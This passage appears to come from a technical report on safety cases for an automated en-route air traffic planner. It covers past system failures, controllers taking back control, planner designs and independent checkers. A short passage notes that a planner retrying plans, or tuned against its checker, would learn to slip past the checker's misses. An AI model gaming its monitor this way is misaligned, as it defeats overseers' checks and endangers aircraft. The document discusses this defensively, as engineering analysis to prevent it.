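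Reports also disagree about the backup. AIN's *Was U-2 Behind L.A. Center Computer Glitch?* (2014), an early report, said the main and backup computers failed at the same time, whereas CBS News reported that a backup helped guide the flights already in the air. Probably the duplicate computer failed with the main one and controllers switched to a separate, simpler system. They could still see the aircraft, but had to pass flight details to other centres by telephone and on paper. The main system was working again after 46 minutes. Hundreds of flights were delayed or cancelled, but there were no accidents.

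This case is the closest of the three to a planner's work, because the computer failed while searching for conflict-free routes. A planner needs a limit on the time and memory it can use on one flight. Mallard limits how deeply it searches, but a limited search can end without an answer. The planner then has to pass the conflict to the controller while there is still time to resolve it.

The FAA added memory and required an altitude in every flight plan. That dealt with the known fault, but security experts told Carrier Management that no single flight plan should be able to disable the system. One of them, Dan Kaminsky, called the flight plan an "attack surface". The insiders thought an attacker would find the exact conditions hard to reproduce because they included an entry by a controller.

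Another expert warned that attackers could fake satellite positioning data. A false jump of 20 miles is easy to reject, but a false drift of 10 knots looks like an ordinary wind error and amounts to 5 miles after half an hour. The first sign would be a growing difference between the aircraft's reported position and its radar position, so the planner should compare the two continuously. Faked signals could also pull an aircraft off course. Parallel lanes in Mallard's airspace are 7 miles apart, so an aircraft that strays more than 2 miles towards the other lane can breach the 5-mile minimum separation.

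### One fault that disables several defences: the British failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped both of the computers that process flight plans for British controllers. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and complied with all the rules. The failure happened in five steps:

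1. EUROCONTROL's system converted the plan to a European format and added extra waypoints (named positions on the route).
2. The British program looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
3. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France, and found DVL in the original plan. There, however, the code stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
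4. The flight therefore seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The program treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that controllers would not receive false information.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The two computers had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software. Their designers intended the backup mainly to cover hardware faults. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate codes, but the supplier missed the necessary logic when writing the program, and the companies' tests did not catch the omission. Even after a good hazard analysis, somebody must therefore check that the software meets each requirement.

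The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination of circumstances. Even if those plans were a random sample, the record would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 5 million plans, with 95 per cent confidence. The system had handled roughly 3 million plans a year since entering service in 2018, so its record was consistent with a failure about every 20 months.

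NATS argued that stopping was the safest response because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty. The review panel still thought the system should have been able to quarantine the bad plan. Stopping protected the controllers, who had up to four hours of flight data in another system, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. A planner can stop safely only if separation is ensured and traffic is within the limit worked out above.

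Engineers call the fraction of failures with a shared cause the beta factor. Suppose a planner sends a dangerous clearance once in 1,000 cases and its checker misses one in 1,000 of those, but 1 per cent of the planner's errors come from bad data that also causes the checker to miss them. Those errors alone let through one dangerous clearance in 100,000 cases, ten times the rate you would get by multiplying the first two figures. Making the checker ten times better at catching the other errors would hardly change the total, so sponsors need evidence for the beta factor they assume.

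A single maintenance job can disable several safeguards at once. On the night of the Überlingen collision, technicians were reorganising Zurich's sectors. Their work removed the conflict alert from the controller's screen, stopped the automatic matching of radar targets to flight plans, and cut the direct telephone lines. The backup telephone system had a separate fault. The controller did not know that the visual alert was off. It would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. A separate audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it.

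One fault could disable a planner, its checker and the ground alert if all three used the same data server or received the same software update. The first sign might be several systems going quiet at once, which staff could mistake for a calm period. The three systems therefore need different data and software, and the checker has to be designed with this in mind. An input that has stopped one system should never go automatically to its backup. Controllers' screens should show which protections are off.

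To find shared causes of failure, analysts need an accurate map of how the systems connect. After the 2023 failure, NATS concluded that keeping such a map up to date was "effectively impossible" and treated this as a minor finding, but the panel considered it a major one. The panel's view is the better guide for a planner, because without the map nobody can support a claim that the planner and checker are independent.

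### Total outage

A fire, a power failure or an attack can disable the planner along with the radar, radios and telephones. On 26 September 2014, a contractor deliberately started a fire that destroyed critical telecommunications equipment at the FAA's Chicago en route centre. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Contingency Plans and Security Protocols Were Insufficient* (2015) criticised the preparations at the Chicago facilities.

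A total outage would be immediately obvious to the controllers, but crews and neighbouring centres might take longer to notice it. Aircraft would continue on their last clearances, which is another reason to require ensured separation. Another centre also needs to be able to reach the crews.

The British failure was much less severe because radar and radios kept working, but it shows how little capacity a manual fallback can preserve. The computers normally processed 700 to 800 flight plans an hour at busy times, while staff could enter about 60 by hand. Flow managers first limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour and later to 30. NATS estimated that matching 80 per cent of the computers' capacity by hand would require about 200 extra staff, cost £10.75 million a year and introduce more errors. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel accepted that hiring them was not justified.

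The limits applied only to flights still waiting to depart from Europe and nearby regions, so long-distance flights already in the air kept coming. A planner's sponsors should therefore count the aircraft that nobody can hold on the ground, and show that the remaining people and equipment can handle them.

Repairs took hours because the knowledge they required was spread among several people. The engineer who could restart the system on site was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to get there. The faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue, so it stopped the system again each time engineers reconnected it. NATS took more than four hours to contact the manufacturer, which estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. A planner's supplier should be on call whenever the planner is in use.

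### A starting hazard table

Sponsors could use this table to start a hazard log for the planner in the scope statement. They would still have to add a severity, a maximum rate and a responsible person for each entry.

| Hazard | Typical cause | First sign | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident but wrong prediction | Missing or false information | Aircraft's speed or path differs from the plan | Confirm each change by radar |
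| Outdated plan stays in force | Storm or runway closure | Crews ask to leave their routes | Link each plan to the facts it depends on |
| Fix creates another conflict | Simulation leaves out later traffic | More new conflicts per fix | Simulate all affected traffic again |
| Traffic too dense to manage unaided | Managers use the planner to add flights | Peaks above the safe limit | Limit based on a planner failure |
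| Conflicting instructions | Unclear priority | Crews query instructions | Cockpit order, then controller, then planner |
| Sectors disagree | Separate plans for one flight | Handover times differ | One agreed plan and a separate telephone line |
| Corrupted or faked data | Bad flight plan or false position | Radar and reported position diverge | Compare sources and quarantine bad inputs |
| Several defences fail together | Shared data, software or maintenance | Several systems go quiet | Separate data and software, and show what is off |
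| Total outage | Fire, power failure or attack | Screens, radios or telephones fail | Ensured separation and help from another centre |

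## Checking that controllers can take back control

Many safeguards against a planner's failures end with a controller taking over. To take over, the controller has to notice the failure, understand the traffic, have time to act, and still be able to do the work by hand. A planner could weaken all four conditions. The controller's miss rate in the barrier formula depends on these conditions, so sponsors have to measure it with controllers who have worked alongside the planner.

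### Noticing the failure

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. The National Research Council cited many studies in which people who monitored for rare events missed more of them or noticed them later. Complacency is the related habit of barely checking a machine that nearly always works. It is strongest when people have other tasks at the same time, as controllers do.

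In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced controllers in a simulation of "free flight", where pilots choose their own routes and have the main responsibility for separation. A reliable conflict aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. When the aid was imperfect, controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. Metzger and Parasuraman had earlier compared controllers who managed traffic with controllers who only watched it. According to the summary *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, those who only watched detected conflicts later, and the gap was largest in dense traffic, where there is least time to recover.

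Gradual failures are especially hard to notice. The National Research Council gives the example of a cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite navigation failed without an alarm. The ship drifted slowly off course, and the crew did not check the other instruments that would have shown the error.

Evidence from working US centres suggests that false alarms do not teach controllers to ignore warnings. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five centres, counting a change in an aircraft's path as a response. Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to miss them. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

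This result is compatible with Metzger and Parasuraman's. The controllers at the US centres were still looking for conflicts themselves, so the alert mostly confirmed what they knew. A planner that takes over the search removes that protection. There may also be a limit to how many false alerts people can tolerate. In West African upper airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). Even a controller on duty for every alert would have seen a true one about once every five or six months.

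Sensors meant to detect lapses in attention are not yet a dependable safeguard. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies, most of them with between 10 and 30 participants. It found that current monitoring systems do not reliably distinguish a controller with too little to do from one with too much, though the two need opposite remedies. It also points out that a lapse in attention leaves no trace in the logs, so incident reports will tend to understate the problem.

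### Understanding traffic that the planner arranged

A controller who notices the failure still has to work out where the aircraft are going and why. People remember changes they made themselves better than changes made by someone else, and the National Research Council concluded that a display of what the automation is doing does not fully make up for this. In one of the experiments it drew on, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that chooses among options using stored rules. When the program failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide. Their loss of awareness depended largely on how much control they had kept over the decisions.

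Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to see whether this holds generally. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much of the work the machine did, and correlated that ranking with performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average correlation was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed and people had to do the task by hand.

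The drop after a failure was much steeper, at −0.90, in experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose or carried out an action. That figure should carry less weight than its size suggests, because only two of these six experiments measured a return to manual work. If it is right, awareness starts to suffer at the scope statement's level 3, when the planner begins to propose solutions, even though a person still has to accept each one.

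*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 204 students took back control in a simple air traffic simulation. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would conflict. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. It missed 6 of the 30 conflicts in both groups. The second group took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many they resolved. The first group raised more false alarms.

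An older experiment did find that people who had worked with more automation were less able to detect collisions after the system failed. General Aviation News (2009) reported that the researcher, Sethumadhavan, had trained 72 people on a simple simulator with four levels of automation.

The results may differ for several reasons. Some experiments measure how fast people respond and others how many conflicts they catch, and a 12-second delay causes a miss only if time is short. Onnasch and colleagues counted only statistically significant differences, which can hide a real effect in a small experiment. They scored Metzger and Parasuraman's study as showing no effect of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in complex real work.

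That doubt is reasonable, and the experiments could either overstate or understate the loss. Working controllers have far more skill than students. But the automation in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment failed about once every 15 minutes, often enough to keep people alert. Staying vigilant would be much harder with a planner that failed once a year. The experiments are good evidence that sponsors should expect some loss, but they are not a sound basis for estimating its size in a safety case.

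*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with automation closer to the planner in the scope statement. Twenty professional controllers worked a busy simulated sector for 24 minutes, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once. For the first eight minutes they had several tools, including a solver that resolved conflicts with small speed changes and marked the aircraft with a clock symbol. The tools then disappeared for eight minutes. They were faulty when they returned, and the solver marked some conflicts as managed without resolving them.

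Sponsors should copy that last phase, because a conflict wrongly marked as solved is one of the planner's most dangerous failures. They would need different measurements, though. Borghini and colleagues were studying brain activity, and they scored performance from expert ratings, the controllers' own ratings and response times to a pop-up question. A safety case should report how many of the false marks the controllers caught, and how long before the aircraft would have lost separation they caught them. The faults should also come after hours of correct operation, since eight minutes is hardly long enough for controllers to become complacent.

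### Accepting solutions unlike their own

Controllers may also reject good solutions because they would have chosen differently. In the 1990s, NASA and the FAA tested an arrival planning system, and the National Research Council expected controllers to reject its advice if it differed much from normal practice. The system's developers let controllers compare the computer's clearances with their own on live traffic before anyone used the advice. Controllers became more confident in the system after they had used it themselves and seen traffic flow at Dallas improve by 13 per cent.

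Trust gained in this way can be fragile. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) notes that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after a mistake. It cites a pilot who thought that one error by an automatic ground-avoidance system would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British controllers, suggests that knowing where a tool goes wrong and how to work around it is a better aim than either trust or distrust. The controllers' existing tools are not dependable in every situation, but their work is still safe because they have this knowledge. A planner that learns from data may have weaknesses that are harder to learn, particularly if they change with each software update. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air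 Traffic Control* (2026) recommends training controllers in the strengths and limitations of AI systems, and protecting their expertise.

Sponsors can test for both problems at once by giving controllers correct and faulty proposals, some of each in the controller's usual style and some in an unfamiliar one. If controllers reject correct but unfamiliar proposals, the planner will bring fewer benefits than its sponsors expect. Accepting faulty proposals because they look familiar would be worse. Mallard chooses from standard controller techniques, so its mistakes might look familiar.

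Acceptance also affects the take-over, because a controller who inherits an unfamiliar arrangement of traffic has to work out its purpose before they can change it safely.

### The hardest cases with the least practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave operators responsible for the situations they could not automate, after long periods without practice. Better automation makes this worse in one respect, because rarer failures give people less reason to expect them.

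If a controller resolves 40 conflicts a day and a planner removes 90 per cent of them, four remain. These would include sudden climbs, flights near storms and conflicts the planner created. The controller no longer gets to practise on the 36 ordinary conflicts, which used to build the skill needed for the other four.

The reply is that overloaded and tired controllers miss conflicts as well, and planning ahead can prevent overload. Griffiths and colleagues' results provide some support for this. Each one-point rise in a student's workload above that student's own average, on a ten-point scale, lowered the odds of resolving a missed conflict by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.4. For example, a student who normally resolved 80 per cent of missed conflicts would resolve about 70 per cent after a one-point rise in workload.

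It is less certain whether a planner would reduce workload and fatigue. In the same experiment, students with the more powerful automation reported slightly less workload, but the difference was not statistically significant, and their fatigue was no lower. In a 1995 European trial described by the National Research Council, 32 working controllers used advanced planning tools. The tools appeared to shift work from the tactical controller to the planning controller, but the team's total workload rose.

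The reply is strongest for a planner that smooths out traffic peaks while leaving controllers enough ordinary conflicts to stay in practice. It fails if managers fill the quieter periods with extra flights, because controllers would then have their old workload but less practice at handling it alone.

Another weakness of the planner in the scope statement is that the planning controller can veto its speed changes but the tactical controller has to deal with whatever goes wrong. The National Research Council warned that the sudden failure of a long-range planning tool could leave the tactical controller more exposed, because someone else had made the changes to the traffic. The tools of the time kept controllers involved partly by making them speak each clearance aloud, and a planner that uses data link removes that step.

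### A take-over time budget

The time budget compares the time a controller needs with the time available before a conflict. Suppose two jets are flying head-on at the same level, each at 480 knots, in a sector of 20 aircraft when the planner stops and an alarm sounds. The distance between them shrinks at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. In the table, the controller reviews every aircraft and deals with this pair last. All the times are illustrative.

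| Step | If 6 aircraft need a new clearance | If all 20 do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Rebuild the traffic picture, at 6 seconds an aircraft | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Speak the clearances and hear them read back, at 15 seconds each | 90 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Last crew responds (30 seconds) and changes level by 1,000 feet (40 seconds) | 70 seconds | 70 seconds |
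| Total | 4 minutes 50 seconds | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| Distance the head-on jets close | 77 nautical miles | 133 nautical miles |

With the 5-mile separation minimum included, the jets must be at least 82 miles apart when the alarm sounds in the first case and 138 miles apart in the second. A controller who spotted the pair early would deal with it first, but the safety case cannot rely on that, because finding the urgent pair is part of rebuilding a mental picture of the traffic.

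The narrow scope statement avoids the worst of this problem. Two jets that enter the planner's 240-mile sector from opposite ends are less than 15 minutes from losing separation. The planner leaves any conflict less than 17 minutes away to the controllers, so controllers already handle these conflicts. A planner with authority over several sectors would not have this protection.

If the planner stops without an alarm, the first warning may be the ground conflict alert, which comes at most two minutes before the jets lose separation. The controller might take 15 seconds to understand the alert and choose a remedy, and another 15 to transmit it. With 70 seconds for the crew and aircraft to respond, the total is 100 seconds, which leaves at most 20 seconds to spare. If a second pair were due to lose separation at the same moment, it would have to wait 30 seconds for the controller, and its remedy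 would take effect at least 10 seconds too late. This is plausible, since Borghini and colleagues' scenario had up to three conflicts at once.

Griffiths and colleagues measured a delay of 12.1 seconds. If working controllers had the same delay when responding to an alert, it would use up more than half of the 20 spare seconds, and the jets would close by another 3.2 miles in that time.

Measured times for the other steps matter more, but the experiments described here do not provide them. They mostly tested how people responded to single missed conflicts, whereas a controller who takes over a full sector has to understand all the traffic. The National Research Council's model of recovery compared the time needed with the time available, but its curves were hypothetical. Sponsors have to time the whole sequence with their own controllers in their own sector.

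They should also use the slow response times. The Council warned that a model based on the median response can lead to a very different conclusion from one based on the slowest. If the median controller needs exactly the time available, half will be too late.

### Four remedies and how to test them

A traffic limit and plans that stay safe after a failure give controllers more time. Regular manual practice and shared tasks are meant to keep controllers ready. The safety case should rely first on the limit and the plans, because both still work if a controller's attention has wandered.

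**Plans that stay safe for a fixed time.** The planner issues only clearances that leave traffic in ensured separation for a set period, as in Mallard's 15-minute test for lost communications. The limit worked out earlier was 24 aircraft for a sector where controllers can manage 20 unaided. At that limit, the time in the table's second column would rise to 9 minutes 44 seconds, so a 15-minute guarantee would leave about five minutes for somebody to notice that the planner had stopped. The drawback is that flights would be less efficient.

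Sponsors can run this test without controllers. They stop the planner at random moments in a simulation of recorded traffic, leave every aircraft on its last clearance, and check for losses of separation in the next 15 minutes. If 3,000 independent stops produce no losses, sponsors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one stop in 1,000 would produce one. They should repeat the test with wrong winds and slow climbs, because a guarantee that holds only when the forecast is right gives little protection.

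The traffic cap of 24 aircraft depends on controllers still being able to manage 20 by themselves. If a year of working with the planner reduced that number to 18, the cap would have to fall to 21. Sponsors therefore need to remeasure unaided capacity regularly, with controllers who normally use the planner. The number of aircraft is also only a rough guide to difficulty. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* (Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 novices on six radar scenarios that varied the amount of traffic and the complexity of the sector. A similar study with qualified controllers would show whether the cap should be lower when many flights are climbing or descending.

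To pass, controllers should take over without warning, with traffic at the cap and at the end of a normal spell of duty, and keep every aircraft separated while the surplus flights leave. As with the prediction intervals, 59 controllers chosen at random would all have to pass to support a claim that at least 95 per cent of the workforce could do so. Many centres will not have 59 controllers to spare for one sector, so the safety case may have to rest on a weaker claim, with a lower cap to compensate. The cap also costs money, because it gives up some of the extra capacity that may have paid for the planner.

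Regular manual practice can improve attention as well as skill. In a 1996 experiment described by the National Research Council, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people in a flight simulation monitor the engines manually for ten minutes in the middle of a long automated session. When the automation resumed, they were about 66 per cent better at detecting malfunctions than before, and the benefit lasted for about 20 minutes. If controllers responded the same way, they would have to work manually for about a third of the time to maintain the benefit.

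Practice on live traffic would probably have to take place in quiet periods, so controllers need a simulator to prepare for a failure at the busiest time. Switching too often between manual and automated control can also harm performance. The Council did not know how fast controllers' skills fade, so sponsors cannot calculate the right amount of practice in advance. Instead, they should time each controller's manual work before the planner enters service, then again six months and a year later. If the slowest controllers still finish within the time budget, the amount of practice is sufficient. Otherwise, controllers need more practice or the cap has to be lowered.

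**Shared tasks.** The controller could keep some decisions throughout the shift, for example by choosing between two or three safe solutions. The experiments suggest that awareness comes from making the choice, but this would take up some of the time the planner was meant to save. The National Research Council cites research by Vortac and Manning, who found that splitting up air traffic tasks made performance worse and suggested handing over whole units of work instead. Under the scope statement, the planner could handle conflicts between cruising flights on one route and leave another route entirely to the controller. But the controller would then know least about the traffic on the planner's route, which they would have to take over if the planner failed.

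Sponsors can test whether controllers are able to take back control by freezing the simulation without warning, blanking the screen, and asking the tactical controller where the aircraft are, which flights the planner has changed, and which will need attention next. The controller should know the flights the planner has changed nearly as well as the others. The simulation should then resume with one conflict falsely marked as solved, and the controller has to find it while there is still time to separate the aircraft.

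## Choosing a planner design whose safety can be argued

If the planner fails, the controller who takes over relies on the planner's last clearances to keep aircraft apart for several minutes. Sponsors therefore have to show that the planner leaves aircraft in ensured separation. How they can show this depends on how the planner makes decisions.

Designers could try to prove that the planner decides safely in every situation, or they could check each plan before any of it reaches an aircraft. Checking plans is much easier. If each aircraft were described only by its latitude, longitude, level and speed, with ten possible values for each, one aircraft could be in 10,000 states and a sector of 20 aircraft could be in 10⁸⁰. No test programme could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Checking one plan for the same 20 aircraft means comparing 190 pairs.

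### Four ways of deciding

| Design | How it decides | What sponsors can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | Matches the traffic to a hand-written rule | Which rule produced each clearance | A standard remedy may cause a conflict further on |
| Optimisation | Adjusts the paths to improve a score | The chosen paths meet the constraints in the model | It may find no answer in time, and controllers may find its paths strange |
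| Reinforcement learning | Applies a policy learned by trial and error | How often it succeeded in the cases tested | Nobody can read the reason for a clearance from the network |
| Search with simulation | Tries standard remedies and simulates each complete plan | The chosen plan stayed safe in every simulated condition | The simulation may be wrong |

Hawk, an agent from Project Bluebird, uses a decision tree of expert rules. Carvell and colleagues say it draws on interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training material. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten routes and reduce the time spent below cruising level. A reviewer can read every rule, but according to Kent and colleagues, rule-based agents generally assume that a standard manoeuvre in a familiar geometry will be safe. For example, turning two head-on aircraft to their left normally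 resolves the conflict, but it may be unsafe if there is a third aircraft on the left.

Falcon, also from Bluebird, uses optimisation. It represents each path as a series of waypoints and levels, then varies them with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best-scoring variations and builds on them. Carvell's team has put both agents through a simulated version of a trainee controller's examination. Optimisers can treat the separation minimum as a hard constraint, but the tidy headings and standard flows that controllers expect are hard to express as a score. The resulting path may meet the constraint and score well, yet still be awkward to put into a radio instruction.

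In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible in a simulator. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) applied this method to en route traffic. Each aircraft was an agent that chose its own speed, and all the agents shared one neural network trained on their combined experience. The network also learned how much weight to give each neighbouring aircraft, so it could handle any number of them. After training, it could pick a speed almost immediately, without simulating the future. It kept aircraft apart in three test cases in BlueSky, a simulator from Delft University of Technology.

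A reward is a weaker safeguard than a constraint. Suppose training deducts 1,000 points for a loss of separation and 1 point for a speed change. An agent that maximises its expected score will leave two aircraft alone whenever their risk of losing separation is below one in 1,000, even if a speed change would remove that risk. Raising the penalty lowers the threshold, but the agent then has to learn from events that rarely happen in training.

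Later agents are better at handling many aircraft, and Kent and colleagues call this scalability impressive. They also say the agents tend to issue constant small corrections, which a controller could not speak and a crew could not reasonably fly. A newer technique combines these corrections into single instructions. But developers still often simplify the airspace so that training succeeds, which makes the results hard to transfer to a real sector.

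Tests with working controllers have been small. In a European project called JARVIS, eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, used an AI conflict-resolution tool to separate simulated traffic over three days, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*. A trial of that size can reveal awkward advice, but it cannot measure rare errors. It also tested a tool that assists controllers, which is easier to justify than an agent that acts alone.

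Search with simulation suits the task in the scope statement better than a learned policy does. The planner needs to handle only cruising flights, with a few kinds of remedy, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking expects high levels of automation to be achievable without AI for simple tasks. Learned agents may well be the most capable planners, and Hobbs and Li cite drone-racing agents that beat human experts. But on so narrow a task, sponsors would gain little from a learned policy and would face a harder safety argument, which would have to cover the regulators' rules for learned components.

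### How Agent Mallard builds a plan

Mallard, the research planner from Kent and colleagues, is the most fully described example of that design. Suppose two jets are flying towards each other on the same route at the same level and will meet in 13 minutes.

1. **Baseline.** Ignoring other traffic, Mallard plans for each aircraft to climb to its preferred level, follow its route and descend as late as its agreed exit level allows.
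2. **Simulation.** The digital twin runs all the plans forward for up to an hour with varied winds and pilot responses, and for 15 minutes without radio contact. A pair that comes too close in any of these runs counts as a conflict.
3. **Diagnosis.** Mallard takes the earliest conflict first, because solving it may remove later ones. It classifies the pair by vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed, which gives 36 classes, each with its own ranked list of remedies. It then finds the instruction responsible, in this case the one that keeps both jets on the centre of the route.
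4. **Repair.** The first remedy for a head-on pair is to move each jet to the lane on its own left. The lanes run 3.5 nautical miles either side of the centre line, so the jets are 7 miles apart. The navigation standard keeps each jet within 1 mile of its lane, which leaves at least 5 miles between them. The rest of each plan, such as the later descent, stays as it was.
5. **Backtracking.** Mallard simulates the whole sector again. If one jet now conflicts with a third aircraft, Mallard tries to repair that conflict too. If it fails, it undoes the lane change and tries the next remedy, a descent. A later repair may extend an earlier one but may not reverse it until the original danger has passed, so the search cannot swing a jet left and right indefinitely.
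6. **Clearances.** Mallard accepts the first complete plan that passes, even if a better one exists. It sends the jets back to the centre line once they have passed each other and are far enough apart. A turn fixed by the clock could put them back on the same line while they were still approaching, if the wind had delayed one of them.

The lanes also help if the radio fails. A jet on a temporary heading might fly straight out of the sector, whereas a jet in a lane follows the lane to the next waypoint.

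With this design, reviewers can trace every clearance to a specific conflict, remedy and condition for acting. They can replay a bad decision and see whether the fault lay in the ranking, the simulation or the data.

### What Mallard has not yet shown

Mallard needs airspace with fixed, satellite-guided lanes, crews who comply with their clearances, and no severe weather. It resolves conflicts between pairs of aircraft, so it may not be able to handle a dense cluster. Kent and colleagues have explained its logic to British controllers, who broadly recognised their own reasoning in it. Early tests covered a few training scenarios with isolated conflicts. These results support further development but do not provide a failure rate for a safety case.

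The published search also fails if any conflict remains after three repairs, so it would fail on four unrelated conflicts in a busy sector even if each were easy to fix. This should be uncommon in steady operation, because Mallard keeps its repaired plans from one cycle to the next. It could happen when Mallard starts up in a full sector, or when a change in the wind invalidates several plans at once. Sponsors should test both cases with traffic at the cap.

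Mallard's developers chose the limit of three repairs during testing and could raise it, but that would require many more simulations. If five remedies are available for each conflict, three repairs can require up to 156 simulations of the sector, and four can require up to 781. Each simulation has to cover several winds and pilot responses, and Mallard is meant to repeat its cycle every few seconds.

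When the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller. Kent's team counts this as a failure in its tests. A jet that descends 4,000 feet to an empty level may pass through other traffic on the way, so the emergency manoeuvre needs at least as much checking as the ordinary plans.

Mallard cannot do that checking itself because it builds and tests its plans on the same digital twin. If the twin overestimates how fast a heavy jet climbs, an unsafe plan will pass the test.

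### The independent checker

Hobbs and Li recommend run-time assurance for control software that is too complex to verify. A simple program, which engineers fully understand, monitors the complex one and changes its output when necessary. Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems, at least until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly.

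The main example in Hobbs and Li (2023) is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter, where the complex controller is the pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It entered service in 2014 and had been credited with saving 13 pilots by 2023. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, so it acts only after a pilot would normally have acted.

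The F-16 system has a big advantage over a planner's checker because pulling up is nearly always safe, and air traffic control has no equivalent maneuver. If the checker blocks a clearance meant to solve a conflict, the conflict is still there, so the blocked clearance has to go to the controller with enough time left to find another remedy.

Changes of level are easy to check. In the earlier example of crossing climbs, flight A might be anywhere from 20,000 to 34,000 feet and flight B anywhere from 26,000 to 36,000. These ranges overlap, so the checker blocks the pair of clearances. If A has to stop at 25,000 feet, the ranges are 1,000 feet apart and the checker allows both. The checker needs no wind forecast or performance model, and its rule is short enough that engineers could prove it correct.

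Speed changes are harder to check. When the planner slowed jet B by 20 knots at 14:02, it predicted that B would pass about 9 miles from jet A at 14:25. With Paielli and Erzberger's typical error, the jets still have about a one in four chance of passing within 5 miles of each other. No checker can confirm that this clearance solves the conflict, only that it creates no new danger in, say, the next 15 minutes.

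The scope statement gives the planner more authority over speed than over level, even though a checker can guarantee only level changes. The reason is that a mistaken 20-knot change usually does less harm than a mistaken descent. But when a speed change passes the checker, the safety case should not count the conflict as solved until the aircraft are close enough for the prediction to be reliable.

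**What the checker must not share.** The checker adds little protection if the same error can defeat it and the planner together.

| Shared item | How one error gets past both | What the checker needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data server | Both record a clearance that the crew never received | Radar tracks and settings sent down by the aircraft |
| Trajectory predictor and wind forecast | Both calculate the same wrong position | Fixed limits on how aircraft can move |
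| Program code | The same bug affects both | Code that another team writes from its own specification |
| Maintenance and updates | One faulty update disables both | Updates on different dates |
| Computer and power supply | Both stop together | Separate equipment, with no clearance sent unless the checker approves it |

Some shared components are unavoidable, such as the transponder that reports an aircraft's altitude. Sponsors should list whatever is still shared and estimate how often it fails.

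The planner should not be able to keep submitting plans until one passes. Suppose it can't produce a safe plan for a situation, and the checker wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000. If the planner submits all 156 plans from its search, the chance that the checker approves at least one is 14 per cent, assuming its errors are independent. After one or two refusals, the conflict should go to the controller. For similar reasons, developers should not train or tune a planner against the checker that will check its plans in operation, because the planner would tend to learn to make the mistakes the checker misses.

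### NASA's two-system concept

Heinz Erzberger and colleagues at NASA designed an earlier system, the Advanced Airspace Concept, with two layers. The strategic layer, the Autoresolver, calculates a possible path, tests it, and tries others until one meets all its conditions. The second layer, TSAFE, is a separate system that looks for conflicts only a few minutes away.

A planner needs both a checker that inspects clearances before they go out and a short-range monitor, such as TSAFE, that tracks what the aircraft actually do. If a data-link message is lost and jet B never slows down, the checker would find no fault because the clearance was sound. The monitor would still detect the two jets approaching each other.

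The Autoresolver has been tested in various large-scale simulations, with results that Brittain and colleagues describe as promising. Such tests can show how often a resolver finds a path that works in the simulator, but they can show how the two layers perform together only if the short-range system is tested on the cases the resolver got wrong. Testing the short-range system on ordinary conflicts would overstate its performance, because the resolver's failures are likely to include cases with awkward geometries or bad data.

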